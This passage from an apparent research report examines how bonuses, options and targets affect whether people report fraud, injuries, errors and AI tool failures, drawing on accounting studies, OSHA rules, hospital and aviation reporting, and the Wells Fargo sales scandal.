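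A 2005 change in US accounting rules helps to separate these explanations. The new rule, FAS 123R, made companies record options as an expense, which led many to cut back on them regardless of what their executives were like. The 2020 study used this change as a test. Temple University's *Unpacking the assumption that stock option compensation leads to earnings management* (2022), apparently a summary of the same research, concludes that the supposed causal effect often does not hold. But *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* used the same rule change and found more workplace misconduct where the chief executive's pay rewarded risk. There is therefore better evidence that risk-rewarding pay goes together with misreporting than that it causes misreporting.

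### Options for ordinary employees

Executives who falsify accounts usually need other people to keep quiet. An accountant or a sales clerk with options also gains from an inflated share price, and can lose that gain by reporting the fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether companies use options to discourage employees from reporting fraud. According to Fortune (2017), the study covered 663 companies that had faced legal action over misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

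The companies that misreported their accounts gave ordinary employees more options in the years they did so than in other years, and more than similar companies did. The options averaged 2.49% of the company's shares at the misreporting companies and 1.62% at the others, according to the finance publication CFO. Misreporting companies that granted ordinary employees more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

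Of the research on company accounts, this study comes closest to showing that pay keeps employees silent. But Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, calls the evidence largely circumstantial and in several respects puzzling. One difficulty is that the sums are small. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, the difference between 2.49% and 1.62% comes to options on about $1,700 worth of shares per employee, and an option is worth less than the share itself. That seems too little to silence someone who has seen a crime, unless the company gave most of the extra options to the few people who knew.

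Managers may also have had other reasons for granting options. Options are easier to hand out while employees believe that the share price will keep rising, and false accounts encourage that belief. Some companies may have had no whistleblowers because employees didn't know about the fraud, rather than because they kept quiet. The sample could also understate the effect, because it includes only companies that were eventually sued. It would miss any company where options kept everyone quiet and the fraud never came out.

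Owning stock should arguably encourage employees to report fraud early, because they lose money if it grows until it ruins the business. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* considers both this possibility and the opposite one, that stock discourages reporting. The effect probably depends on when employees can sell. An employee who must hold stock for five years has more reason to worry about what the fraud will do to the company than one who can sell next month and gain from staying silent until then.

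### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many cases went undiscovered. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron. After Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems. Journalists also examined these companies more closely than others, as did investors who bet on falling share prices.

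The estimate requires two assumptions. Andersen's clients must have been no more likely to misreport than other companies before the scandal, and the extra scrutiny must have uncovered all of their existing misreporting. Then

share normally discovered = discovery rate at other companies ÷ discovery rate at former Andersen clients

The researchers counted only misreporting that began before the end of November 2001 and was discovered by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. For restatements, their figures imply discovery rates of roughly 14% among the former clients and 5% among the rest, so normal scrutiny would have found only about a third of the cases.

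The estimated share of fraud that is detected ranges from 29% for fraud that auditors detected to 52% for SEC enforcement actions. The researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines auditor-detected fraud and restatements, which the new auditors were most likely to catch. An earlier version of the paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the share at a quarter. The later estimate implies that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The researchers use "fraud" loosely, since companies settled these cases before a court could rule on intent.

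The evidence supports both assumptions fairly well. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients showed no more signs of misreporting than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, discovery rates in the two groups were similar again. If the new auditors missed some cases, the true share discovered is below a third.

The study did not establish who inside each company knew about the fraud, so the hidden two-thirds is not a measure of underreporting. But somebody must know about a deliberate fraud, so most of these frauds were probably known to at least one person who stayed silent, if only the person who committed them. The estimate also shows how uncertain the research on pay is. When outsiders miss most cases, a modest difference in detection rates between two groups of companies can create or hide a gap as small as that between 3% and 2%.

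### Taking pay back

A clawback policy lets a firm take back pay it has already awarded. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US listed companies to have one, but the SEC had still not written the detailed rule when The D&O Diary published *Do Clawbacks Lead to Certain Types of Earnings Manipulation* in 2015. The SEC adopted the rule in October 2022, and companies on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq had to have a policy by December 2023. If a company restates its accounts, it must recover the excess incentive pay that its executive officers received over the previous three years. An executive who received a $400,000 bonus based on the published profit, but would have received $300,000 based on the corrected one, must repay $100,000, even if someone else made the error.

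The evidence on clawbacks covered here comes from companies that adopted them voluntarily. *Substitution between real and accruals-based earnings management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared adopters in the five years before the Act with similar companies that had no clawback. Clawbacks reduced the manipulation of accruals, the entries for income and costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands. For instance, an executive can raise this year's profit with an optimistic estimate of how many customers will pay their bills.

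Some companies with clawbacks then began to change how they ran the business in order to raise reported profit. They might cut research or offer discounts to bring next year's sales forward. This doesn't make the accounts false, so there is nothing to restate. Profits and share performance improved for a while, but Chan and colleagues found that the trend reversed after three years. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, similarly linked increases in ordinary employees' options to more manipulation of real activities but not of accruals. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense.

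A fall in restatements after a company adopts a clawback is also hard to interpret. Executives might be making fewer errors, or they might be admitting fewer, since those who would have to repay money may have a say in whether the company restates. An insurer would face the same problem if it took back a claims manager's bonus whenever she reported that the claims-sorting tool had failed, because each report would then cost her more. It could avoid this by taking back the bonus only when someone else discovers a failure that she knew about and hid.

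### From accounts to AI systems

The findings on options are a reason to look at how AI-linked incentives treat failure. A bonus for AI savings that cannot fall below zero works somewhat like an option, because the manager shares in the gains but not the losses. But Burns and Kedia found no link between misreporting and salary or bonus, and Harris and Bromiley found none for bonuses. Most AI-linked pay in company filings is an annual bonus in which AI often has a small weight. The research on accounts therefore gives more cause for concern about executives whose options depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI than about a manager with a 5% adoption goal.

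False accounts also usually require someone to enter or approve a wrong figure, which can be a crime. A manager who ignores drift in the claims tool doesn't have to falsify anything and may be breaking no law. Fear of punishment therefore probably deters silence about AI failures less than it deters accounting fraud.

Accounting rules define what counts as an error, and an outside auditor checks a company's accounts every year. When a company corrects its accounts, the restatement creates a record that researchers can count and that can trigger a clawback of pay. Companies that use AI often have no equivalent rules or audits for it. If the accuracy of an insurer's claims tool drifts, managers can disagree about whether the tool has failed, and nobody has to publish a correction. An insurer that wanted a clawback for AI results would first have to set its own standard, such as 90% accuracy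 in an independent check of randomly chosen claims.

Auditors may not discover misreporting, however. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that detection relied on a range of people, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on auditors, investors or the SEC. People were more likely to report fraud if they had access to information or stood to receive money for reporting it. Claims handlers have the information when a tool misroutes a claim, but they usually get no reward for passing it on.

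The one-third estimate cannot be assumed to hold for AI, because people who commit fraud work to conceal it, while an AI failure may be visible to any customer whose claim is mishandled, or to nobody if it shows up only in statistics. A large company that uses AI could still apply the Andersen method to its own systems. Suppose an insurer has 100 AI systems and picks 20 at random for a thorough outside review. If the reviewers find failures in six of the 20, or 30%, while staff report failures in eight of the other 80, or 10%, then ordinary reporting is finding about a third of the failing systems. With several hundred systems, the insurer could calculate this share separately for departments with and without bonuses tied to AI results.

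## Accident bonuses and the reporting of injuries and errors

A worker whose bonus depends on having few accidents can lose money by reporting an injury, much as the claims manager can by reporting that her AI tool has failed. None of the research on accident bonuses concerns AI, but some of it measures whether injuries are reported, which is possible because an injury often leaves a trace outside the employer's records, such as a medical bill or an insurance claim. Research on hospitals and aviation helps explain what makes people more willing to report.

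### Two kinds of safety bonus

Some employers pay workers a bonus if few injuries are reported, for example $100 each for a year with none. Others pay for safe practices, such as wearing protective gear, or for reports, such as pointing out a dangerous machine. A worker who sprains a wrist in December loses $100 by reporting it if the bonus depends on the injury count, but loses nothing if it depends on wearing gloves. If the employer pays whole teams, and all 20 members of a crew lose $100 when one of them reports an injury, the report also costs the other 19 a total of $1,900, so they may press the injured worker to keep quiet.

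The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed manufacturers about both designs. GAO's *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) estimates that 22% of manufacturers with more than ten workers had injury-count bonuses in 2010, 14% had bonuses for safe practices or reports, and about 10% had both. Injury-count bonuses were more common at large manufacturers (45%) than at small ones (about 13%), and more common among contractors whose customers had asked for their injury rates before signing a contract (38%) than among other contractors (13%). Nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers with injury-count bonuses paid them for having no reported injuries. These manufacturers rewarded individual frontline workers about twice as often as supervisors, so most of this evidence concerns people who report their own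 injuries rather than managers who decide whether to pass on bad news.

GAO also reviewed 26 studies of workplace safety published between 2001 and 2011. Six evaluated safety bonuses, and only two of those looked at reporting. One surveyed nurses in two states and found that bonuses tied to injury counts had no effect on reporting, but it relied on the nurses' impressions of how often people reported injuries. The other found that bonuses for safe behaviour had no effect. Three more studies linked some safety bonuses to lower injury rates, but they did not measure how much of the fall came from fewer accidents and how much from fewer reports.

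The research therefore could not settle whether injury-count bonuses reduce reporting. Several of the more than 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed thought they might, especially when the injury is easy to hide and the reward is large. A 1999 case study, *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, had already explained that it would help to compare reports from before and after an employer introduces a bonus, or from similar workplaces with and without one.

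Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, compared building sites with different policies. They surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters in Illinois and Missouri, 85% of those they approached. The table shows the share of apprentices who said workers on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time.

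| Policy on the site | Sites with the policy | Sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for individuals without injuries | 56% | 45% |
| Rewards for crews with few reported injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reported injuries | 47% | 47% |
| Discipline, or threats of it, for injured workers | 24% | 48% |

Discipline was associated with about half as much reporting, and rewards for workers with slightly more. The result for rewards is only weak evidence against the idea that every bonus tied to injury counts discourages reporting, because employers that offer prizes may also take more care over safety in other ways, and apprentices may not know about injuries that their colleagues hid. Rewards for supervisors are the closest parallel to an AI-linked bonus for managers, but only 58 of the apprentices in this comparison worked on sites that offered them, so the result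 is compatible with reporting being anywhere from 25% less common to 33% more common on those sites.

The carpenters also disagreed with each other. One wrote that only prizes worked, because they made people try harder to be safe. Another described crews hiding injuries and summed up the attitude as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." About 15% of the apprentices knew of colleagues who had used their private health insurance to pay for treatment of a work injury, which keeps the injury out of the compensation system. Of these apprentices, 37% gave the risk of discipline or lost prizes as a reason, but 64% said employers think badly of workers who claim compensation, or might lay them off.

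### The US rules on injury-count bonuses

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, uses employers' injury logs to choose which workplaces to inspect. An employer whose workers don't report injuries may therefore escape inspection. OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016) requires employers to tell workers that they have a right to report injuries, to give them a reasonable way to do so, and not to retaliate against them for reporting.

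OSHA (2016) explained the rule by citing the reconstruction of part of the San Francisco Bay Bridge, where a company offered workers bonuses of up to $1,500 only if nobody reported a recordable injury. California's state auditor concluded in 2006 that the scheme had probably caused significant underreporting. OSHA said that employers would break the rule by denying workers a bonus because they had reported an injury, but could still pay workers for following safety rules or identifying hazards.

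Eight industry groups sued, arguing that the rule unlawfully restricted safety bonuses and post-accident drug testing. In November 2016, a federal court in Texas refused to block it, according to Safety+Health's *Dec. 1 enforcement deadline for recordkeeping anti-retaliation provisions remains on track*.

The rule against retaliation for reporting injuries is hard to enforce when a bonus keeps every employee from reporting. OSHA's *Interim Enforcement Procedures for New Recordkeeping Requirements Under 29 CFR 1904.35* (2016) limited retaliation citations to cases in which its offices could identify an employee whom the employer had punished for reporting an injury or trying to. If the bonus is large enough that nobody reports, OSHA has no such employee to identify.

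In October 2018, OSHA (2018) relaxed its interpretation of the ban on retaliation. An employer may now withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if it has taken adequate precautions to ensure that employees feel free to report. OSHA suggests rewarding workers who identify unsafe conditions, training everyone in their right to report, and measuring their willingness to report. ISHN's *OSHA weakens workers protections against retaliation for reporting injuries* criticised the change as a return to blaming workers. The rule remains in force. eCFR's *Employee involvement*, the government's online copy of the regulation, shows no amendment between May 2017 and August 2026, and OSHA lists the 2018 memo as its letter of interpretation on the ban.

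Even the 2018 memo says that a promise not to retaliate may not be enough when a worker would lose a substantial reward by reporting. It would not be enough for the claims manager. If the insurer removed the whole $5,000 career cost of reporting, she could expect $12,000 from reporting, still far less than the $22,800 from silence, so the insurer would also have to address the bonus.

### Injuries missing from the records

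Probst and Estrada (2010), in *Accident under-reporting among employees*, asked 425 employees in five US industries with above-average injury risks how many accidents they had experienced and how many they had reported. For every accident they reported to their employer, they left an average of 2.48 unreported. Their employers would thus have heard of about 29% of the accidents (1 ÷ 3.48).

Underreporting was worse where supervisors did not enforce safety rules consistently and where employees thought the organisation gave safety little priority compared with its other goals (a poor "safety climate"). In a larger survey of 1,238 employees in 33 organisations, *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) found that supervisors' enforcement predicted underreporting more consistently than the organisation's climate did. Both surveys rely on employees' memories,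 and employees in organisations where people report freely may also view the climate more favourably.

Employers may also leave reported injuries out of their logs. If workers report half of their injuries and the employer records 60% of those, the log contains only 30% of all injuries. A campaign to get workers to report more would not fix the employer's omissions. Similarly, a claims handler may tell a team leader about an AI failure that the claims director never hears about.

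Comparing employers' injury logs with other records can reveal injuries that employers omit. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) did this for contractors at a large US construction site, where a single insurance programme covered everyone. The contractors recorded about 3 injuries per 100 workers a year, while the insurance claims showed about 11 more that they should have recorded. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good one, as *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* also reports.

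Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Unreported workers' compensation claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, matched compensation claims in Washington State with the injuries that employers reported to the national survey. They estimated that employers had reported about 70% of the claims. This share is much higher than at the construction site, but it excludes injuries for which workers never claimed compensation.

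OSHA's inspectors compared employers' logs with workers' medical records. By October 2011 they had audited 264 workplaces, according to GAO, and almost half had errors that would have affected the injury rate OSHA uses to choose which workplaces to inspect. But the most common mistakes were fairly minor, such as recording the wrong number of days off work for an injury. Since the workplaces were not a representative sample, the audits could not show how safety bonuses affect reporting across the country.

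The Australian study *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* (2017) found a much larger gap when it linked a confidential survey of 214 hospital employees in 18 teams to the hospital's injury register. On average, the register contained 4% as many injuries as employees reported in the survey, according to Medical Xpress' *Unreported data for workplace injuries* (2017). Employees may have counted minor injuries that they would not have thought to register, and the researchers matched the data by team rather than by person.

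These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, concludes that underreporting is common but that its level varies with the way researchers measure it. EUROGIP's *Under reporting of accidents at work in Europe* (2023) avoids records of minor injuries and instead estimates how many non-fatal accidents a country should have from its number of fatal ones, since a death is hard to hide. This method works only if the ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents is stable, and it cannot show which workplaces underreport or why.

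Job insecurity and pressure to produce, like bonuses, seem to affect whether employees report accidents. *Job insecurity and accident under reporting* surveyed 786 employees in the United States and 563 in Italy, and found that people who felt less secure in their jobs were more likely both to have accidents and to leave them unreported. Probst and Graso (2013), in *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, found the same among employees who felt heavy pressure to produce. The number of reported accidents could therefore stay the same while the workplace becomes more dangerous.

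Some people fail to report for simpler reasons, such as not knowing the procedure. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 42% of the nurses could describe the reporting procedure only vaguely, and poor knowledge of it was associated with 56% more underreporting. Recent training made no difference. A deployer that finds unreported AI failures should check whether its staff know what to report, and to whom, before blaming their bonuses.

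### Why better-led nursing units recorded more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors, such as giving the wrong drug or dose, in eight units at two US teaching hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. Medical researchers on a larger project had collected the error figures over six months by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff about mistakes. Edmondson surveyed the staff about their nurse manager, their relationships with colleagues and how well the unit performed.

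The recorded error rates ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). Units with better-regarded managers and better working relationships tended to have higher rates.

Edmondson suspected that staff on these units were more willing to talk about errors. To test this, another researcher observed the units and interviewed staff without knowing the error rates or survey results. He found large differences in openness, and the units he judged more open generally had more recorded errors. Nurses there treated mistakes as a normal part of dangerous work and felt able to tell their manager about them. On units with few recorded errors, nurses tried to hide errors from managers who, they said, blamed or humiliated people for mistakes.

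Reviewing charts did not remove this problem. Charts show some errors, but often not a wrong dose that a nurse noticed and corrected in time. The researchers could count such an error only if somebody mentioned it.

Nobody knows how many errors the eight units made. The better-led units might have made more, for example because their patients needed more drugs. The interviews make openness the more likely explanation, but eight units are too few to show how much of the difference it accounts for.

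Edmondson later developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake, ask for help or disagree without being punished or embarrassed. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for instance by discussing errors and asking for feedback. Psychological safety does not require managers to accept poor work. They can set high standards for handling drugs and still thank a nurse who reports a wrong dose.

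Her hospital findings imply that a simple count of reported errors is a poor measure of performance. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per 1,000 patient-days and its staff disclose 80% of them, while another makes 40 and its staff disclose 10%. The hospital records 16 errors on the safer unit and 4 on the more dangerous one. If it pays managers for low counts, it rewards the manager of the dangerous unit and gives the other manager a reason to discourage disclosure. Paying for high counts would also be a mistake, because staff could earn the money by reporting trivial errors or making more errors. The hospital could instead have outsiders observe randomly chosen drug rounds on each unit, and judge managers on how many errors the observers see and what share of those errors staff report.

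An insurer that compares departments by the number of AI failures they report would have the same difficulty. A department with no reports might have a reliable tool, or a manager nobody wants to bring bad news to.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a ridge on its approach to Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

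The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason to distrust an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report unsafe situations to it. NASA's analysts read the reports and may phone the sender for more details. They then remove anything that could identify the sender, return the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing, and add the anonymous version to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

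The system also gives people a direct reason to report their own mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule and files a report, the FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate,
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence,
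- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA does not keep the sender's identity confidential if a report concerns an accident or a crime. It passes accident reports to the accident investigators and the FAA, and information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. These exclusions prevent pilots from using a report to escape punishment for deliberately dangerous flying.

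This protection is most valuable to someone who thinks the FAA may discover the violation anyway. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that air traffic control may have seen it on radar, so filing a report has little downside and may save the pilot's licence. A manager who alone knows that an AI tool is failing has no such reason to report it, and immunity would not replace the bonus she loses when the firm suspends the tool.

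The European Union goes further by making many reports compulsory. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, maintenance staff and certain others to report specified events within 72 hours of learning about them. Airlines and other aviation organisations must also accept voluntary reports, analyse what they receive and act on the risks they find. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct, or when someone seriously disregarded an obvious risk and fell far below the standard of care their job requires. This protection matters when bosses control bonuses and promotions. Each organisation must consult its staff representatives and then write down how it will apply these principles.

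NASA's system received about 400 reports a month when it began and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, about 20 times the original rate. The increase suggests that people trust the system and find it useful, but it does not by itself establish whether flying has become safer or more dangerous. Air traffic has grown, online forms have made reporting easier, and many airlines now run their own reporting programmes and forward the reports to NASA. Some pilots also file mainly to protect their licences. NASA warns that people choose what to submit, so the number of reports about a problem does not measure how often it occurs.

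Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but engines, navigation, collision-warning systems, training and much else have improved, so the accident rate alone cannot show how much reporting contributed. Cases in which someone reported a hazard and someone else then fixed it are better evidence of reporting's value. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are especially useful because people can learn from them before anyone is hurt. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI incidents.

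A rise in near-miss reports is more convincing when recorded injuries also fall, though this combination can mislead too. AIHA's *Silence to safety* (2024) describes a campus of about 3,000 people at the agricultural company Dow AgroSciences, where near-miss reports rose by 24% in the first year of a campaign to encourage them. By 2016, the campaign's fifth year, employees were reporting about 300 near misses a year and the company recorded no injuries serious enough to go in its OSHA log. The campaign may well have prevented injuries, but there was no similar campus for comparison, and a workplace where people hid their injuries would also have recorded zero. Medical or compensation records could help show whether injuries went unreported.

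## Wells Fargo's sales targets and research on whistleblowing

Employees at the US bank Wells Fargo reported thousands of suspected cases of improper selling, but the board did not learn how large the problem was. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over improper sales between January 2011 and March 2016. Its directors first heard that total in September 2016, when the bank settled with regulators. The case left records of what employees reported, what managers did about it and what the board heard. It did not involve AI, however, and a single bank cannot show what would have happened under different targets.

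Most of these records appear in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors. Their law firm held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the investigation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) criticised the investigation as only nominally independent. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw the investigation. The directors' account of what the board knew therefore deserves more caution than their account of the branches.

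### Sales targets, bonuses and jobs

Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, planned to sell more checking accounts, credit cards and other products every year. Its leaders passed its sales targets down to regions, branches and individual bankers, and ranked them against one another. According to Wells Fargo's directors, the leaders expected only half the regions to meet the plan.

Bonuses for ordinary bankers were modest. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Sales made up a third of the bonus requirements for district managers, who were one level above branch managers, and 20% to 25% for region presidents.

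Careers also depended on sales. After 2010, branch managers who missed their targets risked a poor performance review as well as the loss of their bonus. Witnesses said the bank sometimes moved or dismissed people for missing targets, though the investigation did not establish how many. In 2012 one employee complained to the office of Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, that staff would lose their jobs if they missed the targets or were caught cheating. The complaint appears in regulators' charges quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo regulator punishes leaders who created culture of fear*.

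Fear of these consequences seems to have mattered more than the bonuses. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had resigned or lost their jobs over improper sales. The employees often blamed sales pressure and only rarely mentioned incentive pay. The lawyers did not choose the files at random, and someone facing dismissal would rather blame pressure than greed. But the bank's own investigators had also concluded in 2004 that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs. If AI targets work the same way, a usage target in an annual review could discourage people from reporting bad news more than a 5% share of a bonus does. B in the claims manager's calculation would then have to include the value of keeping her job.

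The bank also measured sales quality by the share of new accounts that customers put money into. From 2010, district managers risked losing incentive pay if this share fell below 85%. Some employees responded by moving money between customers' accounts without permission, so that new accounts looked funded. Others entered false phone numbers to keep the bank from surveying unhappy customers. Even with this manipulation, the share of funded accounts fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, a decline that anyone with the figures could have seen without complaints from staff. An insurer that tied the claims manager's bonus to the tool's measured accuracy would likewise give her a reason to tamper with the measurement, unless someone else did the measuring.

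### What employees reported and what the bank did

The bank used the word "gaming" for manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn a bonus or meet a target. Its investigators counted 63 gaming cases in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. In August 2004, one of their managers reported that employees felt they could not meet the targets without cheating, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the targets. Two other banks had dismissed significantly fewer people after changing their incentive schemes. The chief auditor and several others received the manager's report, but according to Wells Fargo's directors there is no evidence that anyone escalated it further. That December, a task force wrote to Tolstedt about gaming but left out the report's contents.

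Allegations of improper sales rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Allegations per employee, a more informative measure because the size of the workforce changed significantly, almost tripled. The resulting dismissals and resignations rose from 61 to 447 a quarter.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined its own oversight of the bank in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). According to this internal review, OCC examiners met with Tolstedt in January 2010 and asked her about 700 whistleblower complaints of gaming. She answered that there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated and dealt with. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had looked any further for the cause.

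The available figures suggest that a lot of misconduct went unreported, but they do not show what share employees reported. Consultants identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorised and that employees may have funded by moving money. That is about 90,000 accounts a quarter, while allegations peaked at 1,469 in a quarter. The two figures are hard to compare because one allegation can cover many accounts and the bank never confirmed that all 1.5 million were improper. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that defence lawyers have also criticised the method behind such estimates.

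Managers usually dealt with reports one at a time, dismissing the employee and leaving the targets in place. In December 2013 the bank's auditors rated its controls effective, partly because it was catching and dismissing offenders. They had not interviewed bankers about why people cheated. In late 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1% of its employees each year for improper sales. He concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly, but the 1% included only people the bank had caught. A claims department could make the same mistake by correcting each misrouted claim without asking why its AI tool misroutes them.

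### How the problem shrank on its way to the board

Tolstedt discouraged her managers from discussing problems outside the Community Bank. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast region, told the bank's chief risk officer that the sales targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt then told her to stop talking to him. The chief risk officer had no power to order changes in the division and relied for information on its risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, who reported to Tolstedt. When the head of investigations drafted a warning about rising misconduct that year, Russ Anderson told him that it made the problem sound "so much worse than it is."

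In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked how many Community Bank employees had been dismissed over improper sales. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft for the committee said that about 1% of employees had lost their jobs in each year, but someone deleted this figure during a call between the division and the bank's lawyers. Every participant whom investigators interviewed said they could not remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that the figure was unreliable.

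The committee instead heard that 230 employees had lost their jobs because of one investigation that began in Southern California. This was about 9% of the two-year total, and several directors afterward believed the problem was mostly local. The board's audit committee received accurate annual figures a year later.

The board may have had more warning than this suggests. OCC reviewers say it had regularly received reports since 2005 showing that sales violations were the largest source of complaints to the bank's internal ethics hotline. The directors agree that their audit committee received material on improper sales before 2014, but say nobody marked it as a significant risk. The material appeared in long reports alongside embezzlement, expense fraud and other misconduct.

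It is less certain that the executives played the problem down because of their pay. The directors thought that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson probably wanted to deal with it on their own terms. The administrative judge, McNeil (2022), concluded in a summary of the case, *Report and Recommendation*, that Russ Anderson and two audit executives had put their own financial interests ahead of the bank's. In January 2025, the OCC (2025) announced decisions finding that all three had failed to escalate the misconduct properly and that Russ Anderson had repeatedly downplayed it.

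All three appealed, and the OCC then settled. It accepted $100,000 and $50,000 from the two auditors, whom it had ordered to pay $8.5 million between them (OCC, 2025). In October 2025 it dropped Russ Anderson's $10 million penalty and her ban from banking, according to Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* (2025). She denies the allegations, and told American Banker that sales misconduct at Wells Fargo was no different from that at other banks. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The case is strong evidence that senior managers understated the problem when reporting it upward, but much weaker evidence that they did so for money.

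### Retaliation: allegations and findings

Former employees alleged in the press that Wells Fargo had punished them for reporting improper sales. The bank's directors wrote in April 2017 that a limited, unfinished review had found no pattern of retaliation. The bank's outside employment lawyers had examined the files of 885 employees who had either given their names to the ethics line and faced discipline within a year, or recently alleged retaliation in the press. Eight files raised concerns. The directors' lawyers also asked 11 former employees for interviews, but only three agreed. A search of personnel files could easily miss retaliation, since a manager who wanted to dismiss someone for complaining could cite missed sales targets instead.

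OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, also investigates some complaints of retaliation against whistleblowers. In 2017 it found against Wells Fargo in two cases. In April, it ordered the bank to reinstate a manager who had lost his job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics line (OSHA, 2017). He had previously received positive appraisals, and the U.S. Department of Labor said his reporting was at least a contributing factor in his dismissal. The department put the compensation at about $5.4 million. In July, OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate a branch manager in Pomona, California, and pay $577,500 (OSHA, 2017). The bank had dismissed her in 2011 after she reported that bankers were opening accounts without customers' knowledge.

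Wells Fargo disputed the Pomona finding and said it would request a hearing (Los Angeles Times, 2017). It could also appeal the April order. Both are therefore findings by government investigators, not final judgments, and two cases cannot show how common retaliation was. A much larger order, for more than $22 million, concerned a commercial banking manager and was unrelated to the branch sales targets, according to OSHA's *US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M* (2022).

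### The pay that the bank recovered

For years the misconduct had almost no effect on managers' pay. The chief risk officer and the head of human resources recommended no reductions for 2014, and for 2015 they recommended cutting the incentive pay of the managers concerned by 1% to 3%. After the settlements of September 2016, the board took back far more. The table gives the largest amounts that Wells Fargo's directors listed.

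| Who lost pay | Amount | Kind of pay |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | $41 million | Stock awards he did not yet fully own |
| John Stumpf | $28 million | Incentive pay he had received in March 2016 |
| Carrie Tolstedt | $47.3 million | Stock options |
| Carrie Tolstedt | $19 million | Stock awards she did not yet fully own |
| Eight other senior executives | $32 million | 2016 bonuses and part of an earlier share award |

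Wells Fargo put the total at more than $180 million. Most of the amounts in the table were pay that the executives had not yet received, and canceling such pay is easier than recovering money already paid. A firm that wants to be able to claw back bonuses tied to AI results could therefore delay part of each bonus until it has had time to check the system.

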